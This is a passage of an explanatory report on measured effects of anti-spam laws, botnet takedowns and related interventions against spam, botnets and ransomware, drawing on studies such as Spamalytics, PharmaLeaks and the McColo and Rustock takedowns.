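# Which interventions reduced spam, botnets and ransomware, and why

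## How spam, botnets and ransomware make money, and how a reduction is measured

Spam, botnets and ransomware are three connected kinds of online crime for profit. Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually advertising. A botnet is a network of infected machines that a remote operator controls through a command-and-control server. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key; most groups now also steal the files and threaten to publish them. For more than twenty years, governments, police forces, banks, mail providers and domain-name companies have tried to reduce all three, and researchers have measured the results of several attempts. Those results are also relevant to a newer problem, the misuse of open-weight AI models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of these models, so their developers cannot take them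 back from criminals.

### One supply of infected machines

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a survey by Thomas, Huang and colleagues of research on criminal markets, separates profit centres, which bring in money from victims, from support centres, which sell other criminals what they need. Spam-advertised shops and ransomware are profit centres. Botnets are mostly support centres, and their operators can make money from an infected machine in several ways. They can use it to send spam or to join a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic until the target stops responding. Booters, websites that sell such attacks to anyone, charged as little as $10 a month in the early 2010s. Operators can also sell access to the machine through a loader, malware that installs other criminals' malware for a fee. Around 2011, a thousand installations cost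 $100–180 in the United States or Britain and under $10 outside the West.

Loaders are the main link between botnets and ransomware. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes SmokeLoader, a botnet that police have since disrupted, as a pay-per-install service whose customers used it for anything from recording keystrokes to deploying ransomware. Ransomware gangs also use denial-of-service attacks to pressure victims who are slow to pay.

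Few of these criminals run a whole business. The spammers of the 1990s chose the products, kept the stock and posted the parcels. Their successors joined an affiliate programme, a business that supplies the product, handles payments and pays independent affiliates a share for bringing in customers or victims. Ransomware-as-a-service works the same way, with a core group supplying the ransomware and affiliates carrying out the attacks. The programme pays only for results, and an affiliate whose programme closes can use the same botnet for another programme. Affiliates therefore have a low switching cost, as McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues observed in *PharmaLeaks*. A switching cost is the money and time an offender loses in replacing a lost resource, and much of what follows depends on how high it is.

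### From a spam message to a paid order

Around 2010, the typical spam campaign sold pills and worked roughly as follows. The operator's server sent each infected machine a message template and a list of addresses, and the machine varied the message slightly for each address so that filters could not match the copies. The recipient's mail server accepted or refused each message, and a filter could move accepted messages to the junk folder. Sender authentication, a set of checks that a message comes from the domain it names, acts at this stage. The link in the message led to the affiliate programme's shop, at a domain name bought from a registrar. Registrars sell names under an ending such as .cn, and the body that runs the ending is called the registry. The customer's card payment went to an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. A supplier, typically in India,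 posted the pills, and the programme credited the spammer with 30–40% of the sale. ICSI's *Click Trajectories* project traced this chain with more than a hundred test purchases and found that a handful of banks handled almost all the payments.

McCoy and colleagues studied databases that had leaked because of a feud between the owners of rival programmes. They checked the leak by looking for their own earlier test orders and found them all. The data included seven months of balance sheets from 2010 for the programme RX-Promotion. Of every $100 in sales, $38.10 went to affiliates, $17.60 to goods and postage, $13.20 to payment processing, $1.50 to domain names and 80 cents to servers. The owners kept $16.30.

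Those proportions suggest that pressure on payment processing would reduce profit more than pressure on domain names. With sales unchanged, the owners' profit would have disappeared if payment processing had cost a little more than twice as much, whereas the price of domain names would have had to rise almost twelvefold to have the same effect.

### The profit formula and the Storm experiment

For the person who sends the spam, the sum is:

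profit = messages sent × share delivered × share of recipients who buy × margin per sale − costs

The share of spam recipients who buy was unknown until Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, in *Spamalytics* (2008), measured it from inside Storm, a large botnet. Storm's infected machines received instructions through other infected machines, which acted as relays. The team ran eight relays and changed the instructions so that links in the spam led to the team's copy of the pharmacy site. The experiment generated no extra spam. Visitors could fill a basket, but clicking "checkout" returned an error, and the team counted that click as a sale. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

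| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88, or just under $98 each. If the affiliate kept half, the margin was about $49, and the formula gives 347.6 million × 0.238 × 1 in 2.95 million × $49, which is roughly $1,370 before costs. At the time, spam delivery sold for a little under $80 per million messages, so a customer who hired a botnet for this campaign would have paid more than $25,000 and lost money even if they had kept all the revenue. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pills themselves, since the pharmacy spam went to practically the same mix of addresses as the spam that spread Storm. In that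 case the cost was mostly the labour of two or three good programmers, and extra messages were nearly free.

The team's relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet, its results imply that the pharmacy campaign earned some $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active, and about $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending. A researcher at IBM had spoken of "millions and millions of dollars every day". The annual figure is uncertain because it rests on a count of only 28, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 40. Some of those buyers would also have abandoned the purchase or had their cards refused, and the team warned against using its rates in any other context. The leaked books provide a partial check. McCoy and colleagues found that Storm's operator earned only $169,000 in direct commissions from the programme SpamIt, whose records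 run from June 2007 to April 2010. The extrapolation implies $1.75 million a year for the affiliate side. The operator may have sold through other programmes too, but the gap is wide enough to treat $3.5 million as a high estimate.

Two smaller results from the experiment matter for later cases. Storm also sent spam that posed as an electronic postcard and carried Storm itself. Per address, people fell for it about 47 times as often as they tried to buy pills. Across the whole botnet, that came to between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day, so Storm could replace many lost machines without help. Most visits to the pharmacy came within a day of the message, but a tenth came between a week and a month later, so a shop that closes early loses some orders but not most of them.

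### From a break-in to a paid ransom

The management database of LockBit, for several years the most prolific ransomware-as-a-service group, leaked in 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the business from the leak, which covers December 2024 to April 2025. An affiliate gets in through an exposed remote-access service, uses stolen passwords, or buys access from specialists known as initial access brokers. Once inside, the affiliate obtains administrator rights, switches off security software, deletes local backups and spreads across the network. The affiliate then copies out valuable files, encrypts the files left on the network, and leaves a note directing the victim to a chat page. There the attacker decrypts a few sample files as proof, names a price in Bitcoin and negotiates. When the victim pays, a small part goes to addresses that the core group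 appears to control and the rest moves on, probably to the affiliate. Affiliates of Qilin, a dominant group of 2025, keep 80–85% of the ransom, according to Europol.

Ransomware profit follows the same formula as spam profit, with different terms: break-ins × share of victims who pay × ransom × share kept − costs. CryptoLocker, an early ransomware of 2013–14, infected more than 500,000 users, of whom 1.3% paid an estimated $3 million in total, according to press reports that Thomas and colleagues cite. That is about $6 for each infected machine, when access to an American machine cost perhaps 10 to 18 cents. The figures are rough and the access prices slightly older, but by this estimate the price of access would have had to rise more than thirtyfold to make the ransomware unprofitable. The Storm spam campaign, by contrast, lost money once its operator had to pay the market rate for delivery.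 An intervention that raises the price of infected machines can therefore make spam unprofitable while barely reducing a ransomware affiliate's profit.

### Four places to intervene

Everything that governments and companies have tried acts on some part of the formula.

An intervention can raise the operator's costs. The usual method is a takedown, an operation that disables criminal infrastructure by disconnecting it, seizing it or taking it over, with or without arrests. Its effect depends on the switching cost, which is the cost of replacing what was lost. Domain names and rented servers are cheap and plentiful, so losing them is only an inconvenience. Losing a chokepoint is more disruptive, because a chokepoint is a resource that many offenders need, that few suppliers offer and that is costly to replace.

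An intervention can also cut the operator's revenue by blocking payments or persuading victims not to pay. In both cases, the operator has already spent money on the attack and earns nothing from it.

Arrests, charges and sanctions target the people involved. Removing a few of them could have a large effect, because income in these trades is very uneven. At the three pharmacy programmes, the top tenth of affiliates brought in 75–90% of revenue, and McCoy and colleagues estimated that stopping between three and ten of them would affect 25–40% of revenue. But removing leading figures attracts successors. In 2013 Russian police arrested the alleged creator of Blackhole, then the leading kit for infecting web browsers, and Thomas and colleagues report that many new kits replaced it.

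Finally, filters, software updates and warnings reduce victims' exposure by lowering the share of messages delivered or the share of people who respond. Because the terms multiply, halving either share halves revenue if the number of messages stays the same. But the sender controls that number and can double it if sending is almost free. Kanich and colleagues report that content filters led spammers to send more, and that blocklists of known senders led them to use botnets in the first place. A good filter can thus increase the volume of spam in circulation while protecting the people who use it.

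### Why effects are hard to measure

Spam and botnet activity varies even without an intervention. Storm sent its pharmacy spam on only 19 of the 26 days observed, and the number of machines at work jumped whenever a new campaign began. An operation against it at the end of a campaign would have looked very effective even if it had done nothing. There is rarely a control group, because a botnet's servers go down for everyone at once.

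Outsiders also count different things. *The Age of DDoScovery*, a 2024 comparison of 24 industry reports and ten data sources on denial-of-service attacks over four years, found inconsistent trends. A decoy server, an internet exchange and a company's own network each capture a different part of the traffic. Estimates of how far spam fell after the hosting company McColo went offline in 2008 also vary widely. McCoy and colleagues cite one academic estimate of 86,000 pharmacy orders a month, covering seven leading programmes, and another of more than 640,000 from a different method. For ransomware, even the unit of counting is unstable. Europol observed more than 120 active brands in 2025, but gangs rename themselves and split, sometimes because of police action, so the number of brands may rise after a successful operation. The LockBit leak contained 208 negotiation chats, but in many of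 them the victim wrote nothing.

The standard remedy for the missing control group is the interrupted time series, a comparison of a measured trend before and after a dated event. Suppose attacks have been rising by two a week and reach 200 in the week police seize a set of servers. The old trend predicts 202 for the following week. If the count is 150, the immediate effect is 52 attacks, or about a quarter. The analyst then asks whether the slope has changed as well, since a drop followed by a steeper climb is soon gone. In its simplest form the model is:

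count in week t = starting level + slope × t + jump × A + change in slope × (weeks since the event) × A + noise

where A is 0 before the event and 1 after it. Serious versions also allow for seasons and for the tendency of one busy week to follow another. The method cannot separate two events that fall in the same week, and it trusts the old trend to have continued. A comparison series, such as the same crime in a country where nothing happened, makes the inference a good deal safer.

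### Four tests for every case

The size of an effect is the difference between the observed level and the projected trend, reported with its uncertainty. A fall from last week's peak is not an adequate measure.

How long a reduction lasts needs to be measured separately, because criminals replace what they lose. Twitter once disabled several million fake accounts before their sellers could pass them on to spammers. Thomas and colleagues report that merchants were selling accounts again within two weeks, because Twitter had done nothing to stop new registrations. Google targeted the cheap phone numbers that account sellers relied on, and the price of a fake account rose by 30–40%. Black-market prices are a useful measure of whether a resource has become scarcer, even when nobody can count the crimes.

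Displacement is the hardest effect to detect. Offenders move to another supplier, place or method after an intervention, so total harm falls less than the local figure suggests. Thomas and colleagues treat displacement as close to certain, based on research on drug markets, stolen goods and prostitution. Yet *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, estimated that each extra hour of a crackdown cut violent crime in the area by 21% during that part of the day, and found no shift to neighbouring areas or later hours. Street violence is a poor model for spam, because a spammer can change hosting company in an afternoon. But the result does show that analysts should measure displacement in each case, because assuming it may lead them to dismiss an intervention that worked.

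The last test is whether harm fell, because volume and criminal income can both fall while harm does not. Mail servers refused about three quarters of the Storm botnet's pharmacy messages, so a fall in that portion would not have helped recipients. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. Halving that income would have cost the criminals $100 million a year, but the saving to everyone else could have been far larger or close to nothing, depending on how much spam the criminals kept sending. A ransomware victim who refuses to pay leaves the gang with no income, but may still lose weeks of work and have the stolen files published.

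## Anti-spam laws in the United States and Canada

In 2003 the US Congress estimated that unsolicited advertising made up over half of all email, up from an estimated 7% two years earlier. It passed the CAN-SPAM Act in response, and the act has been in force since 1 January 2004. Canada's stricter law, usually called CASL, followed on 1 July 2014. In the profit formula, such a law adds a cost to the sender equal to the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. That chance is considerable for a company with a registered office, but it was very small for someone sending through a botnet. This difference explains most of what researchers have measured.

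### Opt-out in one country, consent in the other

The CAN-SPAM Act does not ban unsolicited commercial email, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) pointed out. A company may email strangers until they opt out, and must then stop within ten business days. Each message needs truthful routing information, an honest subject line, a clear notice that it is an advertisement, the sender's postal address and a working way to opt out. Courts can award higher damages if the sender of an unlawful message harvested addresses from websites or relayed the message through someone else's computer without permission. Some of this conduct can also lead to a prison sentence.

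The U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022) allows lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency; other federal regulators in their own industries; state attorneys general; and internet providers. Ordinary recipients cannot sue. A provider can claim up to $100 for each message with false routing information, with no overall limit. For other violations, it can claim up to $25 a message, to a maximum of $1 million. A court can triple either sum if the offence was deliberate. The FTC puts the current civil penalty at up to $53,088 per message.

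Canadian law requires companies to get consent before sending any marketing message. SC Media reported that fines run up to C$10 million, that company officers can be personally liable and that the law covers mail reaching Canadians from any country. The law puts a much heavier burden on a shop with a mailing list than the American rules do. It changes little for a spammer who advertises pills through hijacked computers, because the American rules already prohibited that.

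### No break in January 2004

In *CAN SPAM Act* (2009), the criminologist Alex Kigerl used an interrupted time series to test whether spam changed when the American law took effect. He analyzed 2,071,965 messages that arrived between February 1998 and December 2008 at bait addresses, email accounts that exist only to attract spam. A program grouped the messages into 131 months, checked each one for an opt-out, a postal address and an accurate subject line, and looked up the country of the computer that had sent it. The monthly totals tracked those of the FTC's much larger collection fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.81.

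| Monthly measure | Estimated change under the Act | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Spam received | −12% | 0.69 |
| Share offering an opt-out | −5 points | 0.08 |
| Share giving a postal address | +0.2 points | 0.35 |
| Share with an accurate subject line | −9 points | 0.02 |
| Share sent from US addresses | +3 points | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the Act had done nothing, and researchers usually disregard results above 0.05. By that standard the test found no effect of the Act on volume, but this is weak evidence that it had none. Spam in the archive varied widely from month to month, so the margin of error around the estimate runs from a fall of more than half to a rise of about 70%. The test also measures a sudden change in one particular month, so it could easily have missed a gradual one.

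The one significant result is probably not an effect of the Act either. The share of accurate subject lines had started to fall from about 81% around 2002, before the Act. The program counted a subject line as accurate if any of its less common words also appeared in the message, and its classifications agreed poorly with a human reader's. Kigerl called the result for country of origin inconclusive. The address shows where the sending computer was, and the spammer may have been somewhere else.

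Researchers can more easily show that compliance was low than that it changed. A study of 1,100 messages, cited by Kigerl, found that 14.3% of the spam complied with the Act six months after it took effect, and 5.7% two years after.

### The FTC's defence

The FTC's report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), is more favourable. It credits the law with setting rules that legitimate marketers were following and with giving agencies and providers an additional ground for suing spammers. The evidence that legitimate marketers were following the rules is good. FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers and found that all offered an opt-out and 89 honoured it.

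The evidence that spam declined is weaker. The FTC cited the filtering company MX Logic, which found that spam's share of email fell by 9% in a year, to 67% in the first eight months of 2005. But the FTC also cited another company, MessageLabs, which measured the share at 63% when the Act passed and 65% in July 2005, with a peak in between. America Online reported that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003, but that drop reflects its filters as well as what spammers sent.

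The FTC attributed the fall in spam reaching inboxes to better filtering. Its own staff had found that two free mail services blocked 86% and 95% of the spam sent to test addresses. It also expected technology to do more than the CAN-SPAM Act against "outlaw" spammers, who hide their identity and location. Its press release still claimed that enforcement had deterred spammers. Lydia Parnes, the head of its consumer protection bureau, was more careful, telling reporters that it was difficult to "parse out" the credit between technology and the law (Mark, 2005, in *FTC*).

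### What declined in Canada

Nearly all the figures for Canada's law come from one comparison that the filtering company Cloudmark published in 2015. Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam Plummets 37% in Canada* reports that after the law took effect, spam sent from Canada fell by 37% and the total email Canadians received fell by 29%. These are the two best-known results, and the Canadian government repeats both in ISED's *Canada's anti-spam legislation* as evidence that the law works.

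The second number mostly measures lawful marketing. Cloudmark's analyst attributed the fall to a drop in advertising that "was not technically spam" but lacked the consent the new law required. ITBusiness.ca reports that spam made up 16.5% of the mail Canadians received before the law and 16.6% after it, figures the government leaves out.

Spam's share of messages stayed constant while the total fell by 29%, so the amount of spam also fell by about 29%. Out of every 100 messages before the law, 16.5 were spam. Afterwards the same recipients received 71 messages, of which about 11.8 were spam. If the law had removed only legitimate mail, spam's share would have risen to about 23%.

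It is odd that both kinds of mail fell by the same proportion, since a consent rule gives a criminal abroad no reason to send less. Cloudmark's "spam" may have included some ordinary marketing. *Canadian Anti Spam Law (CASL)*, written by Cloudmark in July 2014, describes how businesses hurried to request consent before the deadline, and how recipients at one Canadian provider then reported more of these requests as spam. Mail volumes may also have been falling for unrelated reasons. Without a comparison country, neither explanation can be excluded.

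The 37% fall in spam sent from Canada is a more promising sign, although 78% of that spam went to the United States. Most of the spam that Canadians received (53%) came from the United States, where Canadian regulators had far less reach. Geist (2017), a Canadian law professor who defended the law before a parliamentary committee, cited the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus's register of the world's 100 largest spam operations. Three years after the law took effect, the number based in Canada had fallen from seven to two. This is consistent with a deterrent effect, but the numbers are tiny, and an operation that moved abroad would drop out of the Canadian count even if it sent as much spam as before.

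Canada's law affected legitimate businesses. MarTech's *Sad To See You Go* describes one company whose new Canadian subscribers fell by 83% in a year. The dating site Plenty of Fish paid a $48,000 fine, and a business representative told ITBusiness.ca that many smaller firms had given up email marketing.

### What the lawsuits achieved

Both laws thus changed the behaviour of companies that regulators could identify and fine. Defenders of the American Act can argue that it should instead be judged by lawsuits, because its main purpose against criminals was to give prosecutors and providers grounds to sue. By December 2005, the FTC, the Justice Department, the states and the providers had brought more than 50 cases. But the FTC had already brought 62 spam cases before the Act, using its general powers against deceptive business practices, so the Act added to powers the FTC already had.

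The larger difficulty was finding the defendant. In a 2004 report on whether to pay informants, the FTC said it was hard to locate spammers, prove they were responsible and obtain money from them. Spammers gave registrars false names, sent mail through hijacked machines and kept their earnings in foreign accounts. The FTC could not compel a foreign registrar to disclose who owned a domain. Under the Act, it could also sue the merchant who paid for the advertising, but the merchant could be equally hard to find.

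Winning a lawsuit did not always produce much money. In one case, American defendants who had advertised websites registered through Swiss and French companies settled for $230,000, but the FTC suspended all but $20,000 because they could not pay. Virus Bulletin's *Does the punishment fit the crime?* (2008) describes two well-known spammers who carried on after earlier suits. One of them, Wallace, announced his retirement in 1998 when America Online and CompuServe sued him, but MySpace sued him in 2007. By contrast, the Act's largest penalty fell on an easily identified company, the security camera maker Verkada, which had to pay $2.95 million in 2024, according to Adaptive Security.

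Prison sentences were rare. Scientific American's *A Tale of Two "Spam Kings"* (2008) counts only "a handful" of jailed spammers, including Adam Vitale, who received more than two years for sending spam to about 1.2 million America Online subscribers. The longest sentence was nine years, given to Jeremy Jaynes under a Virginia law, but the state's supreme court later overturned his conviction. Cloudmark's *Ten Years of CAN-SPAM* (2014) concluded that neither the police nor the large providers had the resources to pursue every spammer. The right to sue became more useful when companies began seeking court orders to seize botnet servers, because they could do this without first finding the operators.

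### Whether prosecutions deterred anyone

A law can reduce spam later through enforcement even if it has no effect on the day it starts. On 1 January 2004, nobody had yet been tried under the Act, so spammers had little more reason to worry than the day before. Suppose each conviction reduced the following month's spam by 10%, and the first came that autumn. A test for a change in spam in January 2004 would correctly find none, even though the Act would later reduce spam.

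Kigerl (2014), in *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act*, made this criticism of earlier evaluations, and it applies to his own first study as well. The alternative is to relate spam to the amount of enforcement in each month:

spam in month t = baseline + b × enforcement in month t − 1 + other influences + noise

If enforcement deters spammers, b is negative. In *Deterring Spammers*, Kigerl applied this approach to 5,490,905 messages from March 1998 to November 2013, using thirteen measures of enforcement taken from news articles. He summarised the results for general readers in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), reporting that months with more trials and convictions preceded months with less spam. Fines made no difference, which he attributed to spammers' high incomes. More days in detention were associated with less spam, but more news reports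 of detentions were associated with more spam. Kigerl's explanation is that short sentences embolden spammers by making the punishment look trivial.

These results are uncertain for several reasons. The number of news articles measures press attention, which is far greater for famous defendants than for obscure ones. So few spammers went to prison that a handful of cases may account for the whole result on sentences. Testing thirteen measures also provides many chances for a false positive. If none of them mattered and they were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual significance threshold is about 49%. Chance is less likely to explain several associations at once, but these measures are not independent, because they describe the same cases. The emboldening effect may therefore be a statistical artifact, since the number of detentions and the total days detained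 tend to rise together, and a regression that includes two such closely related measures can give them opposite signs. Kigerl describes the deterrent effect only as "possible".

Spammers may also have reacted by moving their operations overseas. In early 2004, a source quoted in Network Computing's *CAN-SPAM Still Failing To Slow Junk Mail* said that spammers were already shifting mailings to overseas servers. *Email spam origins* (2016), Kigerl's later study of the same 5.5 million messages, found that more trials and more press coverage predicted less spam with American links, most strongly for American domain names. Domain names are cheap to replace, so part of this decline may reflect spammers switching to foreign registrars.

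Even if spam did fall after a conviction, that would not show that other spammers were deterred. If sending was as concentrated as revenue was at the pharmacy programmes, imprisoning one large spammer could reduce the total because that person had stopped. The benefit of a long sentence would then depend on how quickly someone else took over the business. To distinguish this effect from deterrence, a researcher would need to know how much spam each defendant had been sending, which monthly counts of news articles do not include.

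## Cutting off spam botnets: McColo, Rustock and other takedowns

A takedown can stop a botnet's spam without anyone identifying the spammer, the step that held up so many lawsuits. Infected machines stop sending spam when they lose contact with their command-and-control server, but they stay infected, and their operator may find another way to reach them. From 2008 onwards, hosting companies, security firms, Microsoft and the police tried takedowns against most of the large spam botnets.

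### McColo, November 2008

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that its customers used them to run fake pharmacies, host images of child abuse and control six major botnets, and that complaints had achieved nothing. Many of the botnets' control servers had previously been at Intercage, another American host, which lost its internet connection in October 2008, as Spamhaus reported in *Another one bytes the dust*.

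McColo depended on two larger networks, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, to carry its traffic. The Washington Post showed both networks its findings about McColo's customers, and they disconnected McColo on 11 November. Spam fell at once. McColo's servers still worked, and on 15 November it bought a new connection through a reseller of the European network Telia. The botnets sent spam again for a few hours, until Telia cancelled the connection.

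Srizbi, the largest of the six botnets, had a fallback in which each infected machine calculated a series of random-looking domain names and tried them in turn until a server answered, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). The operators needed to register only one of the names. FireEye, a security company, worked out the calculation and registered the names first, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to. The operators then registered some themselves and pointed them at servers in Estonia. About 100,000 infected machines could have reached those servers over the next 13 hours, and the operators sent out a spam template in Russian, probably as a test. The Estonian host, which Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet* identifies as Starline Web Services, then disconnected the servers.

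Rustock, a smaller botnet at McColo, was sending spam again within two weeks of the takedown and later became the world's largest source of spam. It had appeared to have no fallback, and the botnet researcher Joe Stewart had thought its operators might never regain control of their machines, as Computerwoche reported in *Hosting firm takedown bags 500,000 bots*.

*Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) provides the most detailed evidence on Srizbi. Srizbi used its own network driver, which opened connections with an unusual combination of settings, so the researchers could recognise its machines in traffic records. To estimate the botnet's size, they compared the machines that contacted a university in Wisconsin with those that contacted a company in Tokyo. Suppose 100,000 machines contact one site, 150,000 contact the other and 60,000 contact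 both. If the botnet picks its targets at random, the estimated total is 100,000 × 150,000 / 60,000, or 250,000 machines. The researchers' estimates for April 2008 ranged from 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day.

The old version of Srizbi disappeared permanently on the day McColo went offline. A newer version came back about two weeks later but spread less widely. Srizbi's share of spam at the Tokyo company fell from 30–45% in the spring and summer of 2008 to 2–8% in early 2009. The disconnection did lasting damage to Srizbi, although spammers had begun to move to other botnets.

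Total spam recovered more fully. Google's *2008* (2009) put the initial drop at 70% in its business customers' mail. According to Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), volumes started to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to their old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam grew by an average of 1.2% a day in the first quarter of 2009. At that rate, spam that has fallen by 70% needs about 100 days to recover, and the total reduction over that period equals roughly six weeks of spam at the old level. Two companies' decision to drop a customer therefore had a substantial, though temporary, benefit.

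Spam also recovered unevenly. Mori and colleagues found that spam at a small Japanese research network was almost back to normal by April 2009, while the Tokyo company was still receiving about half as much as at its earlier peak.

### Why reports of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%

In the days after the disconnection, mail providers and filtering companies reported declines in spam ranging from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60%, attributed the lower figures to where spam was counted. Most mail servers check a blocklist before accepting a message, and many statistics include only the messages that pass this check.

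Suppose a server receives 100 spam messages, 60 of them from McColo's botnets. Its blocklist stops 57 of those 60, and 20 of the other 40. When McColo goes offline, the number of spam messages reaching the server falls by 60%, from 100 to 40, but the number that get past the blocklist falls by only 13%, from 23 to 20.

Clayton looked for this effect in seven weeks of mail records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Much of the spam that disappeared was mail that simple checks already rejected. For some customers, the provider refused anything sent to a non-existent address, and these refusals fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. Refusals based on a blocklist also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole.

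Spam that was harder to block also declined. Before the disconnection, the provider's early checks caught between 32% and 56% of spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they caught about 43%, close to the middle of the old range, so the amount that reached the content filter must have fallen sharply too. This saved the provider computing power, since the content filter uses more than the early checks. Clayton's figures cover only spam that the provider caught, so it is unclear how much less spam reached customers' inboxes.

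### Rustock, March 2011

Disconnecting hosting companies soon became less effective. In 2009, spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went offline and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Security companies began targeting individual botnets instead, and disabled or weakened Mega-D, Waledac and Mariposa over the following months. Spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

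To stop Waledac, a court had given Microsoft control of 276 domain names that the botnet used. This would not have worked against Rustock, whose machines contacted fixed numerical addresses. Microsoft feared that Rustock's operators would quickly move to new servers, so it asked the court for permission to seize the existing ones (*Taking Down Botnets*, Microsoft, 2011). Its lawyers relied on a trademark law that allows the seizure of counterfeit goods without notice, because Rustock's spam misused Microsoft's name and advertised fake Viagra. Pfizer, which makes Viagra, supported the case.

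On 16 March 2011, US marshals and Microsoft staff went to five hosting companies in seven American cities to shut down the Rustock botnet's control servers. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that Rustock had more than 100 of these servers, only two of them outside the United States, and that they had been running for an average of 251 days. Dutch police helped with the servers abroad. Microsoft also obtained more than 1,500 fallback domain names that infected machines might try and bought others, while the Chinese computer emergency team blocked registrations in China. Rustock's spam output fell to almost nothing at 14:45 GMT.

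Worldwide spam fell from 52 billion messages a day before the Rustock takedown to 33 billion a day a week later, according to Symantec figures in eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). Rustock had been sending only 13.8 billion a day, so some of the fall must have had another cause. Symantec also found that spam for March as a whole was only about 2% lower, and that the Bagle botnet took over much of the pharmacy advertising. But the takedown came halfway through March, so the monthly figure is a poor measure of its effect.

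Microsoft (2011) counted 1.60 million internet addresses with Rustock infections in late March and 0.70 million in mid-June. Microsoft's count fell to 0.42 million in September. Some owners cleaned their computers, and others presumably replaced them. However, Rustock was rarely the only infection. When Microsoft infected a test computer with a program known to install Rustock, a wide variety of other malware arrived within five minutes. Other criminals could therefore have kept using many of the same machines.

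Microsoft had taken the servers but had not caught the operators. In September 2011 it gave its evidence to the FBI, and it was still offering $250,000 for information leading to the operators' arrest and conviction.

### Twelve takedowns in one set of data

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) is the broadest comparison of takedowns. It used mail collected from 2005 to 2014 by a spam trap, an internet domain made up entirely of bait email addresses. The trap received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses, and the team traced the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries.

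The study's main measure, wickedness, is the number of spam-sending addresses at a provider divided by its number of customers. A provider with a million customers and 2,000 spam-sending addresses on an average day scores 0.2%. Across all providers, wickedness varied between 0.00091% and 0.33% over the decade. It varied far more at individual providers, and at one in Pakistan it rose more than 800-fold in a single week. In a simple comparison of averages before and after a takedown, a jump like that could easily be mistaken for an effect of the takedown.

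The team therefore used an autoregressive model, which predicts each week's level mainly from the level of the week before:

ln W(this week) = a × ln W(last week) + other influences + takedown effects + noise

Here W is a provider's wickedness and ln is the natural logarithm. The other influences include national income per head, spam levels in the surrounding region and the provider's position in the internet's network of connections. The noise term allows for occasional extreme jumps. Estimates of *a* range from 0.976 to 0.994, so most providers' wickedness changes little from week to week.

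Each takedown has a separate coefficient, β, for the week in which it happened and for each of the next six weeks. Because the model works in logarithms, a coefficient of β multiplies the level of spam by e^β. Successive changes multiply, so their coefficients add, and the cumulative change is:

change = e^(sum of β) − 1

For McColo, the first week's β was about −0.19, which is a fall of 17% (e^(−0.19) − 1). The coefficients for the whole period add up to about +0.37, which is a rise of 45% from the starting level (e^0.37 − 1). The team counted any coefficient that was not statistically significant as zero.

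| Takedown | Date | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Nov 2008 | Disconnection | −17% | +45% |
| Mariposa | Dec 2009 | Takeover of control servers | +36% | +35% |
| Waledac | Mar 2010 | Disconnection | Not significant | −4% |
| SpamIt | Oct 2010 | Closed by its owners | Not significant | +6% |
| Bredolab (with SpamIt) | Oct 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −12% | −17% |
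| Rustock | Mar 2011 | Seizure | −20% | −14% |
| Coreflood (with Rustock) | Apr 2011 | Disconnection | −7% | +14% |
| Kelihos | Sep 2011 | Disconnection | +6% | +32% |
| Kelihos variant | Apr 2012 | Disconnection | Not significant | +30% |
| Hermes-Carberp | Jun 2012 | Arrest | +21% | +9% |
| Grum (with Hermes-Carberp) | Jul 2012 | Disconnection | −11% | +49% |
| Virut | Jan 2013 | Disconnection | −22% | +114% |

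Six of the twelve takedowns reduced spam in the first week, but only Waledac, Bredolab and Rustock left it lower after six weeks, and Waledac's effect was small. The team found no significant effects after that.

Results also differed by region. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, spam-sending had fallen in South America and risen elsewhere. Spam-sending in the Czech Republic nearly doubled in the six weeks after the Bredolab takedown. Edwards and colleagues suggest this may be displacement, with operators who lose machines in one region looking for new ones in another. But with 12 takedowns, 14 regions and such erratic data, some large local changes would appear by chance.

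### Why spam rose after Grum and Virut

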